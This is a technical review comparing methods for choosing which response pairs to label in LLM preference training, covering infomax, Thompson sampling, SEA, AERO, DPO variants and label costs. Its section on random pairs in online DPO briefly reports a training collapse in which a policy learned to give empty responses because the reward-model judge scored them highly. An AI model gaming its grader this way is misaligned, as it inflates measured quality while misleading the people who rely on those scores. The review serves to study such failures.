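The constant $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. They found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse, but both gave worse policies than adding the nudge. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the weights in the example would become +0.35 and −0.25. If the reward model gave two responses equal scores, the update would slightly raise the probability of both.

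They don't explain why this prevents the collapse, but the formula suggests a reason. When the update makes a losing response less probable, other text must become more probable, possibly text that no judge has seen. Raising the probability of actual responses counteracts this.

The sampling method also matters here, because at each step the policy samples only from its five most probable tokens. If it sampled from its full distribution, adding a constant weight to every response would have no effect on average. With only five tokens available, the added weight on randomly drawn candidates raises, on average, the combined probability of those five at the expense of all the others. This could stop rare tokens from gradually gaining probability until the text degenerates.

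### Online training differs from offline in more than timing

For each batch of 64 labels, the online arms train the policy on the 64 labelled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 candidates for each prompt. They also generate 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and train on pairs chosen by the reward model's scores, without collecting more labels. Counting both orders, the online arms train on 512 pairs per batch. The offline arm trains on 128, from one random pair per prompt, and doesn't use the nudge.

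The gap between the offline and plain online arms comes from fresher responses, more training pairs, larger differences in quality within those pairs, and a better update rule. Some of these don't require online labels. An offline learner could also write 16 responses per prompt after training its reward model and use the best and worst, without any more labels. The experiment has no such arm, so we can't tell how much of the online advantage would remain.

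The reward model seems to matter a lot. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy online without one, as online DPO does, and the best result from this approach was somewhat better than offline training but well short of the plain online arm. SEA trains its policy with DPO, so its results may not show what the same selection rule would achieve in the DeepMind system.

### How much infomax adds

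The plain online and infomax arms are much more alike. Both sample 16 candidates from the current policy, and both use the same policy update and the same training for the main reward head. The infomax arm has a slightly larger main head, but the researchers found this didn't help the other arms. The infomax arm's ensemble heads train separately and don't change the underlying language model. The difference in results should therefore come almost entirely from which two responses the judge compares.

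Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates without listing the values. They write that all three alternatives do much better than offline training, and that infomax shows a particularly large improvement. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, likewise says that periodic and plain online training help, but less than infomax does. So both online updating and infomax contribute to the tenfold saving.

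The two savings multiply. If plain online training needed 50,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000, online updating would reduce the labels needed by a factor of 4 and infomax by a further factor of 2.5. If it needed 100,000, the factors would be 2 and 5.

Even a clear win for infomax over random pairs doesn't show that the learner needs to model uncertainty. The experiment has no arm that chooses pairs by estimated reward alone, as Boltzmann exploration does, and none that picks the two most dissimilar responses. Random pairs are often near-duplicates, so picking dissimilar responses might beat them without any model of uncertainty.

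In one example of chosen pairs, the prompt asks why the US government ordered people to hand over their gold in 1933. The pair with the least variance consists of two almost identical sentences. The pair with the most variance gives the same answer twice, with different supporting arguments. These examples come from the initial reward model, before it had learned from any labels. Its heads were then random functions of the language model's internal features, so their disagreement mostly reflects how differently the language model represents the two responses. Infomax therefore starts by selecting for variety, and can take account of what the reward model has learned from labels only as training proceeds.

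Infomax also affects the policy directly, because the policy trains on the same pairs that the judge labels. More varied pairs could improve the policy even if their labels were no more useful for training the reward model. An experimental arm that sent infomax pairs to the judge but trained the policy on random pairs would separate the two effects.

### Why infomax, after it lost in 2024?

In the experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues, infomax performed much worse than double Thompson sampling. Asghari and colleagues, a group that shares members with the first, don't explain why they switched to infomax, and they report no results for double Thompson sampling. Infomax may therefore be a good rule in the new system without being the best one. Several differences between the studies could have made infomax more useful, but this is an inference.

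The most important difference is probably how the reward model is used. In 2024 it was used only to pick the best of 100 responses, but in 2026 it is also used to identify the worst of 16 and predict how likely one response is to beat another, so its errors about poor responses now affect the policy.

The candidates also improve as the policy does. Poor responses therefore become rarer, and even infomax, which ignores quality, ends up comparing good ones.

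Another difference is that the number of possible pairs fell from 4,950 per prompt to 120. With more pairs, the highest variance is more likely to come from a very strange response or from chance disagreement among the heads. The larger ensemble reduces the effect of chance, because a variance estimated from ten independent heads is typically off by nearly half, compared with about a seventh for 100 heads.

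The same reversal appeared in SEA, where a pure uncertainty rule improved the trained policy faster than double Thompson sampling did.

### Evidence from other groups

Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results. They don't publish the size of the nudge, the strength of the pull toward the anchor or the learning rates, and the prompts and simulator are internal. Another group could build a similar system but would have to tune it again, and if it didn't get a tenfold saving, it would be hard to tell why.

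The closest independent evidence is *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026), from RMIT University in Melbourne. It compares passive online DPO with SEA and with a new method on three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. All the methods collect labels online, so online collection can't explain the differences in their results.

Their method, also called AERO, uses the ensemble to decide which prompts need a label from the judge. The policy generates 20 candidates per prompt, and each ensemble member votes for the one it rates highest. If the votes are widely spread, the judge labels a pair chosen by a rule close to SEA's. If most members agree, the ensemble supplies the label. AERO resets the threshold for each batch to the point that best separates high disagreement from low.

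A weakness of counting votes is that members may split their votes between two paraphrases. Singhal and colleagues therefore exclude pairs on which the individual members are unsure. If three members put the reward gap at 0, the method drops the pair. If they put it at +2, 0 and −2, the method keeps the pair, because two of the three make confident, opposite predictions.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0:

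| Method | Labels | Win rate corrected for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive online DPO | 12,800 | 37.0% | 32.6% |
| Passive online DPO | 25,600 | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Passive online DPO | 38,400 | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| SEA | 9,300 | 40.6% | 33.4% |
| SEA | 18,300 | 42.1% | 35.7% |
| SEA | 27,300 | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| AERO | 6,600 | 40.6% | 33.3% |
| AERO | 12,500 | 40.9% | 34.7% |
| AERO | 18,300 | 44.4% | 37.4% |

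On the corrected win rate, SEA matched passive training with about a quarter of the labels, and AERO with about a sixth. On the raw win rate, AERO needed about half the labels passive training used. The two measures differ partly because models trained with SEA and AERO wrote shorter answers, which the correction favours. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, SEA passed the final corrected score of passive training with less than half the labels, and AERO with about a ninth. With Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, passive training ended slightly below its first result, so a ratio of label counts would mean little.

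These savings include the benefit of pseudo-labels. At each stage of training, all three methods had worked through the same number of prompts, but SEA and AERO let the ensemble label some of them. To test whether the ensemble's disagreement was useful in itself, Singhal and colleagues ran a version of AERO on the smaller Llama model that sent the same proportion of prompts to the judge but chose them at random. Its average win rate over three runs was lower than AERO's at every label count. This is good evidence that disagreement identifies prompts worth labelling, a task Asghari and colleagues list as future work.

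Measuring uncertainty didn't guarantee a gain. Singhal and colleagues also adapted COPO, which adds a term to the DPO loss to reward rarely seen responses. On the 8-billion-parameter model, COPO finished at 38.9%, below passive training. They ran each method only once at this size, so a difference of one or two points could be noise.

In Liu and colleagues' results and most of the AERO comparisons, ensemble-guided selection saves a factor of two to five over passive online training. If infomax saves a similar factor in the DeepMind system, online updating and the changes that came with it account for the remaining factor of two to five. This estimate is rough because the systems differ. SEA and AERO use noiseless judges and pseudo-labels, which could make their savings larger. The DeepMind policy learns from a reward model throughout, which could make better labels more valuable.

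### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their method would need only 1 million labels to match offline training with 1 billion. To get this figure, they fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

to the infomax and offline arms separately. Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining shortfall from 100% shrinks. Each tenfold increase in labels multiplies the shortfall by $10^{-b}$.

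Two learners have the same win rate when $(n_{\text{on}}/a_{\text{on}})^{b_{\text{on}}} = (n_{\text{off}}/a_{\text{off}})^{b_{\text{off}}}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log n_{\text{off}} = \frac{b_{\text{on}}}{b_{\text{off}}}\,\log n_{\text{on}} + \text{constant}.$$

The two reported matches are 20,000 labels against 200,000, and 1 million against 1 billion. The number of labels grows 50-fold for infomax and 5,000-fold for offline training, so

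$$\frac{b_{\text{on}}}{b_{\text{off}}} = \frac{\log 5{,}000}{\log 50} \approx 2.2.$$

Doubling the labels for infomax therefore has the same effect as using 4.5 times as many labels for offline training. If the two exponents were equal, the saving would stay tenfold regardless of the number of labels, instead of rising to the projected thousandfold.

The projected saving is very sensitive to small errors in that ratio. If we keep the match at 20,000 labels, reducing the ratio by 10% lowers the projected saving to about 430, and increasing it by 10% raises the saving to about 2,300.

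An example with made-up win rates shows how easily such an error could arise. Suppose offline training reached 65% with 20,000 labels and 70% with 200,000, so the tenfold saving corresponds to a lead of five points. If the true figure at 20,000 labels were 64%, with everything else unchanged, the projection would fall from 1,000 to about 270. At 66% it would rise to about 7,200. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about one point if the preference probabilities typically vary by 0.3 between prompts. Using the same test prompts for both arms reduces this problem. So does fitting a curve to many measurements, although errors in successive measurements from one training run are likely to be related.

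The projection also goes far beyond the data. The experiment used 200,000 prompts with one label each, so no arm had more than 200,000 labels. The infomax curve therefore extends at least fivefold beyond the experiment, and the offline curve 5,000-fold. Collecting one million labels would take more than 15,000 rounds of online updates, compared with at most 3,125 in the experiment. Nobody has shown that the nudge prevents a collapse for that long.

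The formula also assumes that both methods would eventually win 100% of comparisons. But on prompts that the starting model already answers as well as possible, the best achievable win rate is 50%. If one prompt in ten were like this, the overall win rate could never exceed 95%, and the curves would have to bend as they approached that limit. As with the 2024 saving, the ratio would be meaningless if offline training levelled off at a lower win rate than infomax.

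The Weekly Salt similarly distinguishes the tenfold saving, which the experiment measured in simulation, from the thousandfold figure, which comes from extending fitted curves.

Even if the projection were accurate, it wouldn't show that modelling uncertainty caused the faster improvement, because it includes no curve for the plain online arm. That arm might also have a higher exponent than offline training, and there is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that online DPO can improve much faster than any learner limited to responses from the initial policy, because each update makes the policy's responses more informative for the next one. In the setting of the proof, where the policy depends on known features in a simple way, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds if each batch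 is large enough, without any estimate of uncertainty. The required batch size does depend on how well the initial policy covers good responses, and the paper also proposes a sampler that removes this dependence by choosing comparisons deliberately.

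## When do uncertainty-guided pairs train worse models than random pairs?

In most experiments so far, choosing pairs with an ensemble has worked better than choosing them at random. Melikidze and colleagues (ICML 2026) found the opposite for two of the best-known selection rules. DPO improved a model half as much with pairs chosen by double Thompson sampling as with random pairs, and about a third as much with pairs chosen by infomax.

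The researchers built each dataset in a single pass over about 60,000 prompts. Thirty open-weight models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response to every prompt. An ensemble of 20 heads scored the responses, and a selection rule picked two. A large language model (Qwen3-235B) judged the pair by rating each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, such as truthfulness, and the response with the higher average won. After every 64 prompts, the researchers trained the ensemble on the labels collected so far. They waited until the dataset was complete, then used it to train a new reward model and, separately, to run DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that had written none of the responses.

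The table shows gains over the untrained starting point, on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks: grade-school mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and AlpacaEval 2.0. RewardBench 2 tests reward models.

| How the pairs were chosen | Average gain after DPO | Reward model's gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
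| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| 32B Qwen model over 0.6B Qwen model, no labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference in scores as meaningful if it is at least 0.008 for models trained with DPO or 0.02 for reward models on RewardBench 2. By that standard, double Thompson sampling is clearly worse than random selection on both, while infomax is worse after DPO but not meaningfully different from random for reward models.

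The DPO result held on all four collections of prompts, the largest with 272,000. In each, double Thompson sampling and infomax did worse than random pairs, while the two rules designed to find a large gap in quality did much better. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tuned the ensemble separately for each rule, and random selection has no ensemble to tune.

The exact gains are less certain. Over five repeated runs, double reverse Thompson sampling gained 0.114 on average after DPO and DeltaUCB gained 0.101, both below the figures in the table. The table's figures may be higher because a search for the best settings tends to pick out lucky runs. In the same repeats, the reward models gained 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random pairs, although those runs may have used settings tuned for DPO.

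### Learning from two weak responses

The gap-seeking rules build on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that a model can improve by learning to prefer one response over another even if it already writes better responses than either. Imitating the better of the two would make such a model worse, but the difference between them still shows how it can improve.

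One experiment measured quality by the number of bold section headings. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response. After it was trained to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it wrote 81, and nearly every word was a heading. When the response with two headings was preferred instead, the number fell to 1.1. When both responses had three headings, the number barely changed.

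Geng and colleagues ran a more practical test with an 8-billion-parameter model and 11 benchmarks. They paired responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always counted the larger model's response as the winner. DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on its original preference data, which relied on much larger models and about $10,000 of judgements by GPT-4o, raised the score to 63.0.

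Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Gains grew with the average gap in quality up to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. The two pairings that made the trained model worse both had a 72-billion-parameter model as the winner and another large model (32 or 14 billion) as the loser. During training, the probabilities of the winning and losing responses both fell. They suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good answers.

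### Why two strong responses make a weak pair

Double Thompson sampling produces pairs much like those two. Its choices in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments came mostly from recent, large models, and the judge's average scores show how close the two responses were:

| How the pairs were chosen | Winner's score | Loser's score | Gap | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 0.046 |
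| Best of four random responses over another of the four | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 0.023 |
| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.016 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 0.120 |
| 32B Qwen model over 0.6B | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | 0.137 |
| Judge's best of all 30 over its worst | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | 0.111 |

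Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses, as designed. Infomax, by contrast, mostly chose small, older models, whose quality is hard to predict because it varies from prompt to prompt. Its winners were the worst in the table, and its gaps were small.

The DPO loss does not depend on how much better the winner is. At the start of training, every pair gets the same weight, whether the judge gave the responses 5 and 1 or 4.9 and 4.8. But two almost equally good responses differ mainly in wording, and the updates from many such pairs largely cancel out. The judge also makes more mistakes on close pairs. If it picks the better response 60% of the time, 40 of every 100 updates push the wrong way, leaving a net 20 in the right direction. At 95% accuracy, the net is 90.

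Two rows of the table come close to a controlled comparison. Double reverse Thompson sampling and the best-of-four rule have winners with the same average score, but double reverse Thompson sampling has much worse losers and gained 0.127, compared with 0.036 for best-of-four. The judge's scores cluster near 5, though, so the best responses could differ in ways the scores don't show.

In a direct test, Melikidze and colleagues reran double reverse Thompson sampling with only the 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters. The gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017, less than random pairs from the full pool had given. With only the 15 smallest models it was 0.073, and with the five largest and five smallest it was 0.090. This supports the proposed explanation that the rule fails when it has few bad responses to choose from, although removing the small models also removes any other differences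 in their writing.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues instead that the quality of the winners limits what DPO can achieve, that the quality of the losers is often unimportant, and that a large gap helps mainly because it tends to come with better winners. The scores above are evidence against this as a general rule, since double Thompson sampling had some of the best winners but one of the smallest gains. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, better winners helped until they were about as good as the model being trained and made little difference beyond that, which suggests that both views are partly right.

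*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) also notes that researchers disagree about whether large or small gaps work better, and derives an ideal distribution for the losing responses. If the winners come from the reference model, its condition amounts to

$$\pi_{\text{lose}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)}.$$

Under this formula, a response with a reward 2 lower than another's should be the loser 7.4 times as often, relative to how often the reference model writes each one. The losers should be worse than average, but not always the worst available. The winners in Melikidze and colleagues' datasets came from other models, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly. But it suggests that a larger gap between winner and loser isn't always better, and in their results the widest gap didn't give the largest gain.

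### A sixth of the labels, or none

DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 labeled pairs chosen by either gap-seeking rule produced a better model than DPO on 60,000 random pairs. This result is the basis for Melikidze and colleagues' claim that their method matches or beats earlier ones with a sixth of the data.

It isn't clear that modelling uncertainty contributes to this saving. The experiments include no rule that pairs the response with the highest estimated reward and the one with the lowest. The nearest substitute is pairing the judge's own best and worst of all 30 responses, which doesn't use uncertainty and gained 0.111, about the same as the five-run average for double reverse Thompson sampling. The ensemble could also probably tell good responses from bad ones after relatively few new labels, because its heads sit on top of an existing reward model that had already learned from other preference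 data.

Pairing the two Qwen models needs no labels and did best after DPO, but its lead comes from AlpacaEval. On the other three benchmarks it gained 0.077 on average, compared with 0.083 for double reverse Thompson sampling. For someone who only wants to run DPO on common kinds of prompt, the cheapest option in this study is therefore to collect no labels.

However, the unlabelled pairs are poor training data for a reward model, with a gain of only 0.100. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the same two models write every pair. A reward model could do well on such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style.

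Reward models also benefited less from careful selection. They needed about 40,000 selected pairs, about a third fewer than the full dataset, to match the results of training on all of it. Random pairs worked well here, which suggests that a reward model needs to be trained on responses of every quality.

### The ranking changes with the training loss

Melikidze and colleagues also trained models on the same pairs with IPO and with SimPO, a loss that drops the reference model and adjusts for the length of each response. The average gains on the four benchmarks were:

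| How the pairs were chosen | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.128 | 0.103 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| 32B Qwen model over 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

Double Thompson sampling did far better with IPO and SimPO than with DPO, but only on large datasets. It matched random pairs with IPO but remained behind them on average with SimPO, because large drops in mathematics and instruction following outweighed a very high AlpacaEval score.

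Random pairs improved just as sharply. Training on the same 60,000 pairs gained 0.046 with DPO and 0.166 with SimPO, so DPO seems to have made poor use of ordinary pairs. The advantage of double reverse Thompson sampling over random pairs shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, which is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. With enough data and a different loss, the gap-seeking rules lost most of their lead, though they still reached their best results with fewer labels.

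With Infomax and IPO, the model's mathematics score fell from 0.758 to almost zero. This looks like a breakdown in training and may not happen every time.

### Random pairs in online DPO

Melikidze and colleagues took all their candidate responses from models other than the one being trained. Oh and colleagues found almost no gain from APL, the rule based on gaps in implicit reward, in online DPO experiments where the current policy generated all the candidates.

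Oh and colleagues used prompts covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with several judges and three runs per setting. With GPT-5 as both judge and evaluator, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on random pairs beat its starting point 54.7% of the time. With APL it did so 49.0% of the time, so training had produced no measurable improvement. When two smaller GPT-5 models were the judges, random pairs led APL by 6.5 and 4.3 points.

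Random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. APL led by more than two points in only six, and in all six the models trained on random pairs had lost more than nine points on average on standard benchmarks. These losses varied greatly between runs, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. In one collapse that Oh and colleagues describe, the model ended up giving empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%, because the judge was a reward model that gave empty responses high scores.

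Oh and colleagues suggest that APL can stabilize fragile training, but this benefit isn't reliable. With one weak judge on general instructions, the APL runs lost 9.4 points on the benchmarks, while the runs with random pairs gained slightly.

APL and DeltaUCB both select pairs with a large predicted gap, so a large predicted gap is evidently not enough. But DeltaUCB predicts the gap with a separate ensemble, while APL uses the policy's implicit reward, which is zero for every response when training begins. APL also draws all its candidates from one model, so very bad responses are rarer than in a pool of 30 models.

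Singhal and colleagues also used online DPO with general instructions and models of similar size, but their ensemble-based methods beat random pairs. The main differences are that they used an ensemble, added extra pairs labeled by the ensemble, and started from models that had already been through more training. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

### A fixed dataset can still benefit

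Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, chose all their pairs before collecting any labels and still did better than with arbitrary pairs. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the shortfall of a policy trained with DPO on $n$ labels is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_D$ describes how precisely the chosen comparisons measure each direction in the policy's parameters, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse on the directions that comparisons can measure. The matrix $I$ describes how much an error in each direction would harm the final policy. A good set of pairs makes the trace small by measuring most precisely the directions where errors would do the most harm. The elliptical bonus instead favours any poorly measured direction, even one that hardly affects the policy.

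Their first language-model test used GPT-2-large, film reviews and only 175 labels. Choosing either the prompts or the responses by this criterion gave a higher reward at the same distance from the reference model. In the second, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 dialogue pairs, and GPT-4.1 preferred its answers more often than those of a model trained on the same number of random pairs. Both tests used old, weak models, so the results don't rule out Oh and colleagues' suggestion that newer models have less to gain.

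Uncertainty-guided selection may work less well when uncertainty is measured with a different model from the one being trained. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which selects pairs using gradients of the policy itself, reports that two models performed very differently when trained on the same selected subsets. In Melikidze and colleagues' study, the ensemble measured uncertainty using features from a 4-billion-parameter reward model, but a different model was trained on the selected pairs. That model may have learned little from a pair with high ensemble uncertainty.

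### What could explain the conflict?

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Who writes the candidates | When the policy trains | How it learns from labels | Measure | Chosen pairs against random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | one fixed model | never | reward model picks the best of 100 | win rate | double Thompson sampling ahead |
| Liu and colleagues | current policy | throughout | mainly DPO | win rate | mixed rule ahead |
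| Asghari and colleagues | current policy | throughout | through a reward model | win rate | infomax ahead |
| Singhal and colleagues | current policy | throughout | DPO | win rate | ensemble methods ahead |
| Oh and colleagues | current policy | throughout | DPO | win rate, benchmarks | APL level or behind |
| Han and colleagues | reference model or existing data | once, at the end | DPO | reward, win rate | chosen pairs ahead |
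| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 other models | once, at the end | DPO, IPO or SimPO | four benchmarks | double Thompson sampling and infomax behind with DPO |

Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Oh and colleagues updated the policy throughout and saw no benefit, while Han and colleagues trained once on a fixed dataset and saw one.

The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the DPO result either. With DPO, double Thompson sampling gained 0.037 on AlpacaEval and random pairs gained 0.077, even though AlpacaEval measures a win rate, as most of the favourable studies do. The choice does matter with SimPO, where double Thompson sampling was slightly ahead of random pairs on AlpacaEval but behind on the average of all four benchmarks.

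The training loss explains part of the conflict, since double Thompson sampling caught up with random pairs when IPO replaced DPO. The source of the candidates probably explains more. When the policy writes all the candidates itself, it can already produce even the best of them, and lowering the loser's probability corrects something the policy does. When both responses come from much larger models, the loser may be better than anything the policy would write. The experiment with the 15 largest models supports this explanation, but it tested double reverse Thompson sampling rather than double Thompson sampling. Melikidze and colleagues didn't run the direct test, which would use double Thompson sampling on the trained model's own responses and keep everything else the same.

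The findings on double Thompson sampling also conflict less than they first appear to, because none of the favourable studies shows that it trains a better policy with DPO than random pairs do. Dwaracherla and colleagues used it to train a reward model. Liu and colleagues compared it only with other ensemble rules, and in their study it was SEA's mixed rule that beat random pairs.

The results for reward models conflict. Double Thompson sampling produced the best reward model in Dwaracherla and colleagues' test, but in Melikidze and colleagues' test it produced a worse one than random pairs did. The first test only required a reward model to find the best of 100 responses from one language model. The second, RewardBench 2, covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and more, and a reward model trained almost entirely on excellent responses may do badly on it. The two groups also used slightly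 different versions of double Thompson sampling.

Infomax's results are easier to reconcile. On three of the four prompt collections, its pairs trained a slightly better reward model than random pairs. In Asghari and colleagues' system, the policy learns from the reward model's predictions, and the size of each update depends on how far the predicted preference is from 50%. Without the small constant nudge, a pair with a predicted preference of 55% gets a weight of 0.05, and one with 95% gets 0.45. DPO initially gives both a weight of 0.5. A close pair can therefore improve the reward model without pushing the policy far in a doubtful direction. Neither group has tested this explanation. Doing so would require training a policy in that way on the pairs that did badly with DPO.

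## What do the saved labels cost, and would the savings hold with human annotators?

Choosing pairs carefully saves labels but takes more computing time. A passive learner generates two responses for each label. An active learner generates $N$ candidates, scores them all and sends two. Let $c_{\text{label}}$ be the cost of one label and $c_{\text{gen}}$ the cost of generating and scoring one candidate. If selection reduces the number of labels by a factor of $k$, it is cheaper overall when

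$$c_{\text{label}} + N c_{\text{gen}} < k\,(c_{\text{label}} + 2c_{\text{gen}}).$$

When $N$ is larger than $2k$, this is the same as

$$\frac{c_{\text{gen}}}{c_{\text{label}}} < \frac{k-1}{N-2k}.$$

If selecting from 16 candidates per label cuts the number of labels fivefold, it lowers the total cost when generating a candidate costs less than two-thirds as much as a label. With 100 candidates and a twofold cut, a candidate must cost less than 1/96 as much as a label. Selection is always cheaper when the number of candidates per label, $N$, is at most twice the factor $k$ by which it cuts labels, because the passive learner then generates at least as many responses in total.

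The formula leaves out training. It also assumes that a passive learner has no other use for extra candidates, which isn't always true. In the experiment by Asghari and colleagues, the plain online arm also generated 16 responses per prompt, because its policy trained on the best and worst of them, so infomax added little computation beyond running 100 small heads.

### When the judge is cheap

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that they used 600 GPU-hours to generate 30 responses to each of about 61,000 prompts, 600 to judge the responses, and 32 to run the selection loop. They judged every response in advance to compare many rules. In normal use, the judge would evaluate only the chosen pair.

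These figures come to about 1.2 seconds of GPU time to generate a response and the same to judge it. Labeling a pair therefore takes about as much GPU time as generating two candidates. With 30 candidates per prompt, selection has to cut the number of labels about eightfold before it saves GPU time, so the reported sixfold saving isn't quite enough. By these estimates, 60,000 random pairs would take about 79 GPU-hours, 10,000 selected pairs about 110, and 5,000 selected pairs about 55. Melikidze and colleagues describe their gains as mainly a saving in annotation rather than generation.

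A smaller pool of models would lower the break-even saving from eight with 30 candidates to three with ten, if the cost per candidate stayed the same. But the tested ten-model pool kept the five largest models, which probably account for much of the generation cost.

The result also depends on whether the judge reasons before scoring. Melikidze and colleagues had theirs score without reasoning, which made it about 15 times faster. With reasoning, a label would take as much compute as 30 candidates, and a twofold saving in labels would be enough. Reasoning wouldn't have improved the labels, though, since the judge agreed with the dataset's existing preferences 73.5% of the time with it and 76.7% without it.

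Singhal and colleagues measured the cost of online training. These are the totals for three runs with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Responses generated | Labels from the judge | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive online DPO | 384,000 | 192,000 | 67 |
| SEA | 3,840,000 | 135,900 | 170 |
| AERO | 3,840,000 | 81,800 | 160 |

Generating ten times as many responses multiplied total computing time by about 2.5. For each label it avoided, AERO used about 3 extra seconds of GPU time and SEA about 6.6. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about a quarter of a cent for AERO and half a cent for SEA, so both would save money unless a label cost less than that.

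AERO also trained a better model, so counting only the avoided labels understates its value. After about 12 GPU-hours per run, it had a higher win rate than passive training given the same computing time. In this experiment, the extra computation would have been worthwhile even if labels were free. Part of that benefit comes from the pseudo-labels, and the same judge supplied the training labels and measured the win rate.

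### When an expert is the judge

At $3 per GPU-hour and the speeds in Melikidze and colleagues' study, generating and scoring 30 candidates costs about three cents. If an expert charges $5 to compare two answers, reducing the number of labels by 1% would more than cover that. For expert labels on ordinary chat responses, the computing cost therefore hardly matters, and the value of selection depends on whether it saves any labels.

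That changes if each candidate is expensive, for example because an AI agent has to work on a long task to produce it. If a candidate costs 50 cents and the expert still charges $5, 30 candidates and a label cost $20, compared with $6 for a random pair and a label. Selection then has to reduce the number of labels by a factor of at least 3.3. Generating fewer candidates would lower this threshold but also give the selection rule less to choose from.

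### Simulated judges share the learner's assumptions

In the main language-model studies, a reward model or a language model, rather than a person, labelled pairs as the selection rule chose them. Li and colleagues, for example, state that they used only public or synthetic data.

Asghari and colleagues' simulator draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner fits its reward model under the same assumption, so its noise model is correct from the start. Because the simulator is much larger than the policy, the experiment tests whether the learner can learn a complicated reward, but it doesn't test noise that departs from the Bradley-Terry model.

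People can depart from the Bradley-Terry model just by making careless mistakes. If annotators click the wrong button 5% of the time, even a far better response wins only about 95% of its comparisons. A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry would conclude that the gap in reward is never much more than 3, and would treat some of the mistakes as evidence about the reward.

Annotators also differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, describes models that give each annotator $j$ a separate parameter $\beta_j$ for how closely their choices follow the reward. In the usual form, the chance that this annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

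$$\sigma\big(\beta_j\,[r^*(x,y) - r^*(x,y')]\big).$$

When the reward gap is 1, an annotator with $\beta_j = 2$ picks the better response 88% of the time, while one with $\beta_j = 0.5$ picks it 62% of the time. When two responses are nearly equal, a label from the first annotator carries 16 times as much information about the gap. Choosing who labels a pair could therefore matter more than choosing the pair, and some methods choose both. A simulator with a single reward function and a single noise level can't test whether the choice of annotator matters more.

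In most of their experiments, SEA and AERO used a judge that made no random errors. This could make pseudo-labels look better than they would with human annotators, because an ensemble would learn more slowly from noisy labels and its own labels would probably be less accurate. When Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of AERO's pseudo-labels, 76.4% matched the judge's choice. A single run that sent only 15% of prompts to the judge used 10,400 labels and reached a final win rate of 66.2%, at least as good as the roughly 64% that AERO usually reached with about 27,000.

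### The judge that labels also grades

Asghari et al., Liu et al. and Singhal et al. all measured win rates with the same judge that supplied the training labels. Learning the judge's quirks therefore raises a policy's win rate, and a method that learns faster from the judge may also learn those quirks faster.

Singhal and colleagues checked their results against AlpacaEval, which uses a different judge. They ranked the four methods by each measure at three stages of training for three models. The two rankings were positively correlated in all nine comparisons, with coefficients from 0.4 to 1. This is only moderate support, because two rankings of only four methods can easily agree by chance.

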